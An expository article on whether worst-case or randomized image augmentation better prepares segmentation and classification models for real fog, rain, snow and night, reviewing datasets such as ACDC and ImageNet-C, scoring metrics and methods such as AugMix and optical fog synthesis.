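# Worst-case versus randomized image augmentation for real fog, rain, snow and night

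## Training on altered images for weather the training set lacks

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its training examples as well as the originals. In computer vision, the alterations range from mirroring and cropping to synthetic fog, and each altered copy keeps the label of the original photograph. Engineers use augmentation partly to prepare a model for conditions missing from its training photographs, and bad weather is a common case. They can choose the type and strength of each alteration at random, or they can search for the alteration on which the model currently does worst and train on that. Researchers call the second approach worst-case or adversarial augmentation. Most experiments that directly compare the two approaches date from 2019 to 2022.

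### A street model in fog and at night

Many driving models learn from Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken mostly by day and in clear weather, with 2,975 finely labelled training images. The task is semantic segmentation, in which the model assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, person or sky, whereas in the simpler task of classification it gives one label to the whole image. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which runs from 0 to 100.

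Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) tested models of this kind on the 2,000 test images in ACDC, their set of 4,006 labelled street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network at the time, was trained only on Cityscapes. It scored 50.0 in rain, 45.7 in fog, 42.0 in snow and 25.0 at night. HRNet, which was better than the older DeepLabv2 in clear weather, fell from 80.4 on Cityscapes to 35.3 on the bad-weather photographs, where DeepLabv2 scored 38.0.

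The drop is smaller now but remains. *FRIEREN* (2025) reports a model that scores 81.86 on Cityscapes and 61.85 on the ACDC photographs. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes a system built on CLIP and DINOv2, two large pretrained vision models. Its segmentation training used only Cityscapes, and it scores 83.7 in fog, 75.3 in snow and 74.2 in rain, but only 57.9 at night. DINOv2 dates from 2023, so the 2019–2022 augmentation experiments could not have used it, and their gains were over weaker starting models.

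Altered training images might help because much of the 2021 drop came from unfamiliarity with the weather, though no training can recover information that bad weather destroys. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ on labelled photographs of one condition, its score rose from 45.7 to 68.7 in fog and from 25.0 to 59.2 at night, so the photographs contained much information that the clear-weather model had failed to use. Some of this gain was not specific to the weather in the training images. The fog-trained model scored 40.7 at night without having seen any night images, perhaps because it had adapted to the camera, the Swiss streets or low contrast in general. Some difficulty remained after training. Buildings, vegetation and traffic signs were harder to segment in the dark, and snow made road and sidewalk look alike. People and bicycles scored lowest in fog, probably because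 distant ones are small and faint.

Labelled bad-weather photographs are the obvious remedy, but labelling them is slow. Annotators spent an average of 3.3 hours on each image in the ACDC dataset, or about 13,000 hours in total. A Cityscapes image with synthetic fog added needs no new labels, because the cars and pedestrians stay in the same places. It is unclear whether training on synthetic fog teaches a model anything about real fog. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) cite earlier experiments in which networks memorized the particular kinds of image damage they had trained on. For instance, training on some kinds of blur could fail to help with others.

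### Two objectives

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. In segmentation, the standard version averages this loss over the pixels. Training adjusts the model's weights, $w$, to reduce the average loss over the training set.

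To bring in the weather, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, write an altered image as $G(x,\delta)$. Here $x$ is the original image, $G$ is a procedure that changes it, and $\delta$ is a nuisance parameter that controls the change. The parameter may be one number, such as fog density, or a whole vector that steers an image generator. Random augmentation then has the objective

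$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[\,\ell(G(x,\delta),\,y;\,w)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is the label, $\ell$ is the loss and $P$ is the distribution from which the settings come. In words: find the weights with the lowest loss on average, over the images and over random settings. The worst-case objective of Robey and colleagues replaces the second average with a maximum:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\, \ell(G(x,\delta),\,y;\,w)\,\Big]$$

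The set $\Delta$ contains every setting that the engineer allows. Each training step first holds the weights fixed and searches $\Delta$ for the setting that gives the image the highest loss, which is called the inner maximization. The step then changes the weights to lower the loss at that setting. The objective still averages over images, so "worst case" means the worst alteration of each image, not the worst image. Unless $\Delta$ is very small, the search is approximate. It may follow the gradient of the loss uphill for a few steps, or draw $k$ random settings and keep the one with the highest loss (worst-of-$k$ selection).

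The same formula covers the better-known pixel-level adversarial attack, in which $G(x,\delta)=x+\delta$ and $\delta$ changes each pixel separately, within a limit small enough that a person sees no difference. A weather alteration has far fewer controls and makes a large, visible change. Fog cannot alter one pixel on a stop sign without altering the pixel next to it, so the search is much less able to exploit odd weaknesses of the network.

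### Three fog densities

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to Cityscapes with a standard optical model. Each foggy pixel $I$ is a blend of the clear pixel $R$ and the colour of the atmosphere $L$:

$$I = R\,t + L\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the object in metres, $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and $\beta$ is the fog density, the nuisance parameter of this alteration. The table gives three of their densities. The losses are invented for illustration and are all for the same image and the same state of the model.

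| Density β | Visibility | Light arriving from 100 m away | Current loss (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | about 600 m | 61% | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | about 300 m | 37% | 0.7 |
| 0.02 | about 150 m | 14% | 1.3 |

If random augmentation draws the three fog densities equally often, the expected loss is 0.8. Worst-case augmentation trains only on the densest fog, with loss 1.3, for as long as that density has the highest loss. If the loss in dense fog later falls to 0.6 while the loss in medium fog is 0.65, the search switches to medium fog. Worst-of-two selection falls between these methods. At the starting losses, it picks dense fog five times in nine, medium fog three times and light fog once, for an expected loss of 1.0.

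The outcome depends heavily on which fog settings are allowed. If the densest is removed, the worst case becomes medium fog. If a fourth setting is added instead, with $\beta=0.06$, visibility of about 50 m and an assumed loss of 2.9, worst-case augmentation uses it at every step. In those images, only 0.25% of the light from a car 100 m away reaches the camera, but the label is still "car". Random augmentation with equal draws is harmed too, but three quarters of its steps still use the lighter fogs.

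Only random augmentation uses the distribution $P$. An engineer who thinks light fog is common could draw the original three densities with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which lowers the expected loss to 0.58. With the worst-case objective, that knowledge can only help decide where $\Delta$ ends, but the advantage is that nobody has to guess how often each kind of fog occurs. It is also possible to compromise between the two objectives. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) has a chapter on balancing average and worst-case performance.

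In 2017, Sakaridis and colleagues took a network trained on clear Cityscapes images, trained it further on 498 images with synthetic fog of a single density, and tested it on 101 photographs of real fog. The network scored 34.9 mIoU without synthetic fog and 37.6, 37.8 and 36.1 after training at the three densities in the table, in that order. The densest fog helped least, which they attribute to the predominance of light and medium fog in the test photographs. On synthetic test images, however, each model held up well in fog lighter than its training density and got worse in denser fog, which is an argument for training on dense fog.

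These two findings support opposite conclusions, and neither comes from a test of worst-case augmentation, because the fog density was fixed rather than adjusted to the model's loss. A gap of 1.7 points on 101 photographs is also weak evidence. Still, the experiment shows that the hardest fog in the set need not be the most useful for a given collection of real photographs.

### Severity, hardness and diversity

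Severity is how strongly an alteration changes the image; in the fog example, $\beta$ sets it. Hardness is how high the current model's loss is on the altered image. The two rise together in the table, but they don't always. A slight colour shift may raise the loss more than a heavy blur, and the same fog becomes easier as the model learns. Diversity is how widely the altered images spread over the possible alterations. Uniform fog at three densities has little diversity, however thick the fog is.

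*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) treats the hardness and diversity of altered images as complementary. The paper plots a network's internal features for altered versions of small photographs from three classes. Images from AugMix, a method that blends random alterations, spread over a wide area but seldom came near the boundaries between classes. Images from a pixel-level attack crowded into a small region along those boundaries. A search for hard images can therefore keep producing similar images.

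Training images can also be too hard. *AROID* (2023) reports that, in training against pixel-level attacks, accuracy and even robustness decline once the images are harder than the model can fit, and that the best level of hardness differs from model to model. The same seems likely to hold for weather, but this is an inference from pixel-level results.

### How the experiments keep score

Accuracy is the share of images, or in segmentation the share of pixels, that a model labels correctly. Road and sky fill much of a street photograph, so a model can have high pixel accuracy and still miss most pedestrians. Mean class accuracy corrects for this by computing the share of correct pixels in each class and averaging those shares.

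A model can still inflate its accuracy on "person" by labelling too many pixels as people. The mIoU score penalizes this. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014) sets out both measures in terms of $n_{ij}$, the number of pixels of class $i$ that the model assigns to class $j$, and $t_i$, the total number of pixels of class $i$. For a single class,

$$\text{accuracy}_i = \frac{n_{ii}}{t_i}, \qquad \text{IoU}_i = \frac{n_{ii}}{t_i + \sum_{j\neq i} n_{ji}}$$

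Class accuracy and IoU have the same numerator, but IoU's denominator also counts false positives, the pixels of other classes that the model wrongly assigned to class $i$. If a photograph has 100 person pixels and the model finds 80 of them but also labels 20 road pixels as person, accuracy for the class is 80% and IoU is 80/120, or 67%. Since no class can have an IoU above its accuracy, mIoU cannot exceed mean class accuracy on the same predictions, and a results table that shows a higher mIoU contains a mistake. The gap can be large, as with one network in the 2014 paper that had 90.0 pixel accuracy, 75.7 mean class accuracy and 62.4 mIoU.

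Mean corruption error is the metric for ImageNet-C, a classification test with 15 types of computer-generated image damage at five severities. For each type, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by AlexNet's corresponding sum. AlexNet is an early image classifier. The score is the mean of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and the standard ResNet-50 scored 76.7. Because the score covers noise, blur and digital damage as well as weather, a model can improve it without getting any better in fog.

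Calibration error measures the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the images to which it gives 70% confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues compute the root mean square of this gap across confidence levels. A model that misreads a snowy sign with 95% confidence is more dangerous than one that misreads it with 40% confidence, but both mistakes lower accuracy by the same amount.

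All of these scores are averages. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure corruption robustness as expected accuracy over the kinds of damage that occur, and contrast it with adversarial robustness, which is accuracy under the worst small change. Worst-case augmentation therefore trains a model for worst-case accuracy, while the tests measure average accuracy. It may still score higher than randomized augmentation if the model learns something from hard images that random draws seldom supply.

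Searching for the worst-case settings also takes more computation. Wang and colleagues put the training time of their worst-case method on ImageNet at about 1.5 times that of AugMix, and that of traditional adversarial training at about ten times that of AugMix. To test whether training on the worst alteration produces a model that does better in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, a fair comparison needs a random-augmentation run with the same network, alterations, severity limits and computing budget, so that only the way of choosing the settings differs.

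## Which test images show real fog, rain, snow and night

A fair comparison also needs test images that show real conditions, but papers on robustness use "natural" for both real snow and snow that a program added to a photograph. Their test sets fall into four kinds: clear photographs degraded by a short program, real photographs with rendered weather, scenes from a simulator, and photographs taken in actual fog, rain, snow or darkness.

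### Programmed, rendered and simulated weather

Software generates the image damage in ImageNet-C and in CIFAR-10-C, its counterpart for very small images. Both use the same 15 types of damage, of which only four (fog, frost, snow and brightness) count as weather. Neither includes rain or night. Real fog makes far objects fainter than near ones, but the fog program cannot do this because ImageNet photographs have no distance data.

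Foggy Cityscapes, the set with three fog densities described above, is better in this respect because its optical model uses distance. Apart from the fog, its images still show clear-day conditions, with dry roads and headlights off.

The snow and rain in CURE-TSR (Challenging Unreal and Real Environments for Traffic Sign Recognition) are almost certainly added by software, so results on them are evidence about synthetic weather. The dataset holds about 2.2 million images of 14 classes of traffic sign, and some of the most direct comparisons of random and worst-case augmentation use its snow and rain. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calls these "natural corruptions", but "real" in the dataset's name refers to the signs, some of which are photographs and some computer-generated. The dataset has 12 challenging conditions, each applied at five severity levels,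 with exactly 3,334 test images of snow and 3,334 of rain at every level. A program that runs over a fixed set of images produces equal numbers automatically, whereas it would be impractical to photograph equal numbers of signs in five graded strengths of real snowfall.

Fully simulated street scenes, such as those from the video game GTA5 or the virtual city SYNTHIA, are easy to label, but success on them may not carry over to real weather. Sakaridis and colleagues tested this with eight methods that adapt a segmentation model to a new kind of image without labels for the new images. All eight had been tuned for adapting from simulated scenes to Cityscapes. When they were used to adapt from Cityscapes to ACDC, six scored below the model with no adaptation, and the ranking on the simulated benchmarks poorly predicted the ranking in real weather. These were adaptation methods rather than augmentations,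 but the result is a reason not to choose an augmentation by its score on simulated scenes.

### ACDC

ACDC is the main set of real images for this question. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded it over several days of driving in Switzerland, mostly in towns but also on highways and in the countryside. Each recording has only one adverse condition, so the foggy drives were by day and without rain or snow. Snow counted whether it was falling or lying on the ground. The team kept only the stretches where the condition was intense, so ACDC doesn't represent typical conditions.

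They chose 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night from these videos, with at least 20 seconds or 50 metres between any two images from one recording. Each condition has 400 training images, 100 for validation (106 at night) and 500 for testing. No location appears in more than one of the three sets, even in different weather, so a model cannot improve its test score by memorizing streets from the training images. The test labels are secret, and researchers submit predictions to a server.

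Every image has a clear-weather partner. The team drove each route again on a clear day and matched images from the two drives by their GPS readings, in the order of travel. A newer version of the dataset includes these partners in its total of 8,012 images, and Sakaridis and colleagues have labeled 1,503 of the partners.

ACDC's annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty from the bad-weather photograph. They then used its clear partner image and the surrounding video to fill gaps and correct mistakes. About 85% of the pixels kept their first label, another 7.5% got a label only in the second stage, and the last 7.5% stayed unlabelled and are excluded from the score. The mIoU on ACDC therefore includes regions that a person could not reliably identify from the photograph alone.

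Those regions affect scores most at night. Sakaridis and colleagues also scored DeepLabv3+ with a variant of mIoU that gives a model credit for marking such pixels as uncertain. Perfect marking raised the score by 7.9 points at night, 4.4 in fog and 1.5 in both rain and snow. Augmentation of any kind therefore probably can't fix some of the low night scores.

### Other photographs of real weather

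Before ACDC, few real images of these conditions were labelled for segmentation. The table gives the counts that Sakaridis and colleagues report. Foggy Driving is the set of 101 photographs from the 2017 fog experiment.

| Labelled images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1,000 | 1,006 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| BDD100K (segmentation part) | 23 | 345 | 213 | 765 |
| Dark Zurich | 0 | 201 | 0 | 0 |
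| Foggy Driving | 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foggy Zurich | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 40 images, a difference of a point or two between methods means very little. Dark Zurich is also small, but it has matching images taken in clear conditions and uses the same two-stage labelling as ACDC.

BDD100K contains 100,000 driving videos tagged by weather and time of day. Sakaridis and colleagues report that its segmentation labels for bad weather contain severe errors. The larger part of the dataset is for object detection, in which a model draws a box around each car or pedestrian, and about 40% of those images show night. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) note in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* that images tagged "rainy" often show only a wet road.

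IDD-AW, another driving dataset, comes from the Indian institute IIIT and has 5,000 labelled images of rain, fog, low light and snow on unstructured roads. It would be a useful second test for a method developed on ACDC, because its streets look very different from ACDC's.

### What changes along with the weather

When a model moves from Cityscapes to ACDC, more than the weather changes. ACDC was filmed with a GoPro, a small action camera, and includes highways and country roads as well as city streets. Its snow images also differ in season, with bare trees and winter coats. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that location is not among the differences, since both datasets come from central Europe. That seems too strong, because a country road looks different from a city street even within one country.

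*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) tested how camera, year and country affect a classifier of shopfronts. It trained the classifier on Google StreetView pictures of North American businesses, all taken in 2019 with one camera system, then changed one factor at a time in the test pictures. The error rate was 27.2% on matching pictures, 28.6% with an older camera, about 28% for earlier years and 56.7% in France. AugMix lowered the French figure only to 55.4%. If the same holds for road scenes, location matters far more than the camera, though Swiss streets presumably resemble those in Cityscapes more than French streets resemble North American ones.

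There is a similar hint in ACDC's own results. Training DeepLabv3+ on ACDC's fog images raised its score in fog by 23 points, and training it on the rain images alone raised it by 19.5. At night, the gain was 34 points from the night images and 21 from the rain images. The rain images may again have helped because they share the camera, the Swiss roads or low contrast in general with the fog and night images.

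Labelled clear partner images can separate the effect of the weather from the effect of a new dataset. Suppose a model trained on Cityscapes scores 80 on Cityscapes, 70 on ACDC's clear images and 46 on its fog images (the numbers are invented). Then 10 of the 34 lost points come from the camera, the place and the roads, and the other 24 come from the fog. Similarly, if an augmentation adds three points both in fog and on the clear partners, it has made the model better at handling a new dataset, but the result doesn't show that it helps with fog in particular.

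ACDC's pairs are not ideal for this because cars and pedestrians move between drives and GPS matches the viewpoints only roughly. The camera was also in front of the windshield for the clear and night drives but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so reflections and drops on the glass can appear in only one image of a pair.

Gella, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *WeatherProof*, criticize ACDC's pairs for such differences and offer more closely matched ones. Their set has about 174,000 real images, 26,200 of them for testing. The two scenes in each pair are so nearly identical that both images share one set of labels, and almost any gap between a model's scores on the two is due to the weather. The ten classes include tree, road, building, sky and three types of terrain, but not cars or people, so WeatherProof cannot show whether a model misses a pedestrian in the rain. It does not cover night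 either.

Researchers can also keep the camera and country roughly fixed by staying within one dataset. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector on BDD100K images from clear weather and tested it on other BDD100K images. Its average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms, was 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. A second detector, trained on daytime images, fell from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night. The drop in rain almost disappears within this dataset, but so many of the rain images show only wet roads that this is weak evidence about a downpour. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trains its detectors on clear daytime BDD100K images and tests them on ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night images. This design is less controlled because the dataset changes together with the weather.

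### From corruption scores to real photographs

Testing on ImageNet-C is easy, and many papers on augmentation report few other results. Two large studies from 2020 have conflicting findings on whether these scores predict performance outside the benchmark.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Better classifiers tend to do better everywhere, so the study corrects for ordinary accuracy. It defines the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

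$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the changed one, and $\beta$ is the accuracy that one would expect on the changed set from the trend among 78 ordinary models. A model that merely follows the trend has $\rho=0$. On ImageNetV2, a fresh collection of photographs that imitates the original test set, effective robustness had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to programmed corruptions. That is about 6% of the variance. No single corruption was a consistent predictor either.

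This result is weaker evidence against ImageNet-C than it appears, because none of the seven natural test sets in the study is a weather set. They contain new photographs of ordinary objects, neighbouring video frames and images selected because an earlier model had misclassified them. Learning to recognise objects in fog would not obviously help a model on any of these.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* reached the opposite conclusion, using 1,000 blurry photographs collected from Flickr. Every kind of intervention that helped on ImageNet-C (larger models, self-attention, varied augmentation and pretraining on more data) also helped on real blur. Augmentation also helped with paintings, toys and other renditions of objects. The error rate on these renditions fell from 63.9% to 58.9% with AugMix, and to 53.2% with AugMix and DeepAugment combined. DeepAugment distorts images by passing them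 through a neural network with randomly altered internals. Taori and colleagues confirm an effect on the renditions, where the combination has an effective robustness of 11.2 points by their own measure.

For weather, Hendrycks and colleagues go too far in calling their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. They name snow, fog and low-light noise among the corruptions that matter in practice, but they photographed only blur, which is probably among the easiest to imitate with a program.

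Michaelis and colleagues come closest to answering the question, because they tested the same augmentation on programmed, rendered and real driving conditions. They trained a detector on the original images plus a copy of each, repainted in the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Cityscapes-C is Cityscapes with the 15 types of damage from ImageNet-C. The numbers are average precision.

| Test images | Source of the condition | Standard training | With repainted copies |
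|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes-C | programmed | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, densest fog | rendered | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K night | real | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| BDD100K snow | real | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K rain | real | 27.6 | 28.0 |

Every row shows a gain over standard training, and the paper concludes that synthetic and natural robustness are connected. However, the relative gain is about 40% on both synthetic sets, compared with 5% at night, 3% in snow and 1% in rain. Some of that difference is due to BDD100K's mild weather, which leaves less lost accuracy to recover, and the detectors for the two datasets were also trained on different images. The paper also counts Foggy Cityscapes among its "natural distortions", although its fog is synthetic. Without it, the evidence for real weather consists of absolute gains of one point or less.

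Training on rendered fog can fail to improve segmentation in real fog. A model trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6 mIoU on ACDC's real fog images, while RefineNet, a segmentation network trained on clear Cityscapes images, scored 46.4.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, propose that an augmentation helps with the corruptions it resembles, which fits most of these results. In their opening experiment, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different simple alterations and tested them on motion blur, which none of the alterations included. Geometric alterations such as shifting helped a lot, and colour changes did not help at all. Training overlaid several altered copies of an image, and overlaid shifted copies look like motion blur.

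To measure resemblance, they ran images through a network that had seen only default augmentation and recorded how each alteration changed the network's last hidden layer, on average over many images. Call this average change $f(a)$ for an augmentation $a$ and $f(c)$ for a corruption $c$. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a\in A}\big\|\,f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

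where $A$ is a large random sample of what the scheme produces, 100,000 alterations in their experiments. Only the closest alteration counts. They chose the minimum over the average because networks learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise.

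They then trained classifiers with 512 schemes, one for every subset of nine basic alterations from AugMix. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so closer schemes usually gave lower error. The correlation was 0.68 for fog and 0.65 for snow, but only 0.27 for brightness, perhaps because brightness varies so much between photographs. The measure may therefore be less useful for night images.

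If resemblance drives the scores, they should get worse on a benchmark that resembles nothing in the usual augmentation schemes. Mintun and colleagues built such a benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, by writing 30 new corruptions and selecting the ten farthest from ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a standard model would do about as well on it as on ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates in percent. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, and AutoAugment uses combinations of alterations that an automatic search found.

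| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian are tied on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps 5.3 of its 8.9 points of improvement over standard training. Patch Gaussian keeps 1.1 of its 8.8 points and falls behind AutoAugment. Five robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation show no consistent decline, so the new benchmark is unlikely to be simply harder. Broader augmentation schemes generally keep more of their improvement, probably because they are more likely to include something close to an unfamiliar corruption.

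The distance measure did not predict how AutoAugment performs in fog, and it does not explain why training on images in the style of paintings also did worse on the new benchmark. Mintun and colleagues did not test any real photographs. Their suggestion that resemblance may explain the disagreement between the two 2020 studies is plausible but untested. They reason that programmed blur looks like real blur but not like anything that sets ImageNetV2 apart.

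In one of their side experiments, a model trained on about 1,000 fixed AugMix alterations, drawn at random, did as well as one trained on AugMix's usual millions. Using only the alterations closest to the test corruptions raised accuracy by about one more point, while using only the most distant ones lowered it by about five. Including some alterations near the test condition seems to matter much more than including them often. A random scheme with a wide range may therefore get most of the available benefit. A worst-case search could add useful alterations that random draws almost never reach, or it could crowd out the ones that resemble the test. Its score on a single benchmark would not show whether the method is better in general or just happened to favor alterations that suited that test.

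The usual safeguard is to keep the test corruptions out of training. Mintun and colleagues argue that similar corruptions should be kept out too, and that the extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C for tuning are too similar to the test corruptions to be an independent check. By this standard, a model trained on rendered fog should not be tested mainly on Foggy Cityscapes, because the same optical formula produced its test images. The model's designers could tune the fog settings on ACDC's validation images and use the hidden test labels once, at the end. They should also report results on rain, snow and night, where the images look least like the training fog, and on the paired clear images, where a gain cannot come from handling fog better.

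## Random mixing and randomly sampled weather

Random augmentation can apply generic changes, such as rotations, or add synthetic fog, rain, snow or darkness with random settings. Either way, it is the baseline that a worst-case method has to beat. On photographs of real weather, both kinds usually add at most a few points, and the largest reported gain probably has other causes as well.

### How AugMix blends an image

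AugMix starts from a list of simple operations, such as rotating an image, shifting it or posterizing it (reducing the number of brightness levels). Hendrycks and colleagues left out everything that overlaps with the damage in ImageNet-C, including changes of brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness. The procedure for one training image is:

1. Draw three operations at random, each with a random strength. Apply only the first, the first two or all three, with equal probability. The result is one chain.
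2. Build two more chains in the same way, each starting again from the original image.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and average the three results with those weights.
4. Draw a random number $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend the original image with that average.

If $c_i(x)$ is the result of chain $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the final image is

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

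The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution and $m$ from a Beta distribution. With the settings in the published pseudocode, every combination of weights is equally likely, and so is every value of $m$.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the chains change it to 100, 180 and 60. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average is 50 + 54 + 12 = 116. If $m$ is 0.6, the final value is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 116, or about 166.

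Blending keeps the image recognisable even when a long chain of operations distorts the photograph badly, because each chain supplies only a sixth of the final image on average. Segmentation needs more care than classification, because a shifted copy of a car in the blend no longer lines up with the car's pixel labels.

AugMix also changes the loss. It makes two blended versions of each image, and the model predicts class probabilities for the original ($p_0$) and for both versions ($p_1$ and $p_2$). Training then minimizes

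$$\ell(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}\big[p_j\,\|\,M\big],\qquad M=\frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Without $\lambda$, that term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is zero when the three predictions agree and can never exceed the logarithm of the number of classes. Suppose that there are two classes and the model gives the correct one probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.7, the three KL terms are 0.116, 0.026 and 0.192, and the divergence is 0.111. Most of it comes from the third prediction, so training pulls that one hardest towards the others. The label enters only through the original image.

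This consistency loss is separate from how AugMix chooses alterations, and it makes the model process three images instead of one. A fair comparison with a worst-case method has to use the same loss for both methods.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured each part's contribution with a Wide ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10-C. The error rate was 26.9% with standard training and 17.0% with one random chain per image. Blending several chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2%. Random chains alone account for almost two thirds of the improvement.

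AugMix helps less with weather than its overall score suggests. It lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C by 12.2 points, but the average reduction for the four weather types was under 9. The error fell from 75 to 67 for fog, compared with 79 to 58 for reduced contrast.

AutoAugment, the source of AugMix's operations, automatically searches over policies, which are combinations of operations with set probabilities and strengths. It keeps the policies that make a trained model most accurate on held-out images. The policy is therefore learned but not adversarial, because the search selects alterations that lead to fewer errors later rather than those that raise the current loss. RandAugment replaces most of this search with random draws and tunes one strength for all operations. *TrivialAugment* (2021) tunes nothing and applies one random operation at a random strength to each image.

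It isn't clear that learning the augmentation policy helps. Hendrycks and colleagues found that random chains beat AutoAugment's learned policy on CIFAR-10-C, with an error of 17.0% against 23.9%. On ImageNet-C, AutoAugment did better, with a mean corruption error of 72.7 against 76.1 for random chains. It also beat AugMix on ImageNet-C's fog, with an error of 64 against 67.

### Fog from an equation

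To sample fog, a program can use the optical model from the three-densities example, $I = Rt + L(1-t)$ with $t=e^{-\beta d}$, and draw a new density $\beta$ for each image. The second term, called airlight, is daylight that the fog scatters towards the camera.

Suppose that a dark car with brightness 60 stands on a road with brightness 120, the atmosphere has brightness 220, and $\beta$ is 0.02.

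| Distance | Light getting through | Car | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, no fog | 100% | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 20 m | 67% | 113 | 153 | 40 |
| 100 m | 14% | 198 | 206 | 8 |

The airlight is the same for the car and the road, so it cancels out of the difference, and contrast is multiplied by $t$. Visibility is the distance at which $t$ falls to 0.05, or $2.996/\beta$. Meteorologists call it fog only when visibility is below 1 km, so $\beta$ must be at least about 0.003 per metre.

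The formula assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that the light is even, which rules out night fog with glowing headlights. It also requires the distance to every pixel, but Cityscapes provides only rough estimates with large holes. In 2017, Sakaridis and colleagues filled these holes by fitting flat surfaces to patches of similar colour and then smoothing the result. They also discarded sunny scenes because fog with sharp shadows looks wrong, leaving 498 of the 2,975 training images.

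This care helped a little. On their 101 photographs of real fog, a model trained on the full method's images scored 37.8 mIoU, compared with 36.2 when they filled each hole with the nearest known distance. Both models were trained with a learning rate that shrank over time. With a constant learning rate, they scored 34.4 and 32.9, both below the 34.9 of the network that had seen no synthetic fog. The learning-rate schedule therefore affected the scores about twice as much as the quality of the fog did, and training on synthetic fog helped only when the rate shrank.

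In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) instead used 25,000 entirely computer-generated foggy street scenes. Models trained on these scenes outperformed earlier approaches on real fog in and around Zurich, and combining the scenes with the earlier kind of data improved the results further.

### Rain, snow, night and image generators

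The other conditions have no comparably simple equation, so programmers combine several effects. In *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues (2024) make rain by darkening the image and adding thin fog. They then generate random noise, smear it into streaks, keep the most prominent ones and blend them in. They make snow in a similar way, with flakes instead of streaks. More elaborate methods add a grey sky, reflections on the road and droplets on the lens.

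For night, *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) darkens the sky, weakens the colours, shifts them away from blue and lowers the brightness. Part of the darkening is a gamma correction that raises each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 2.3, so 0.9 becomes 0.78 and 0.5 becomes 0.20. These adjustments cannot add the light from headlights or street lamps that were off in the original image.

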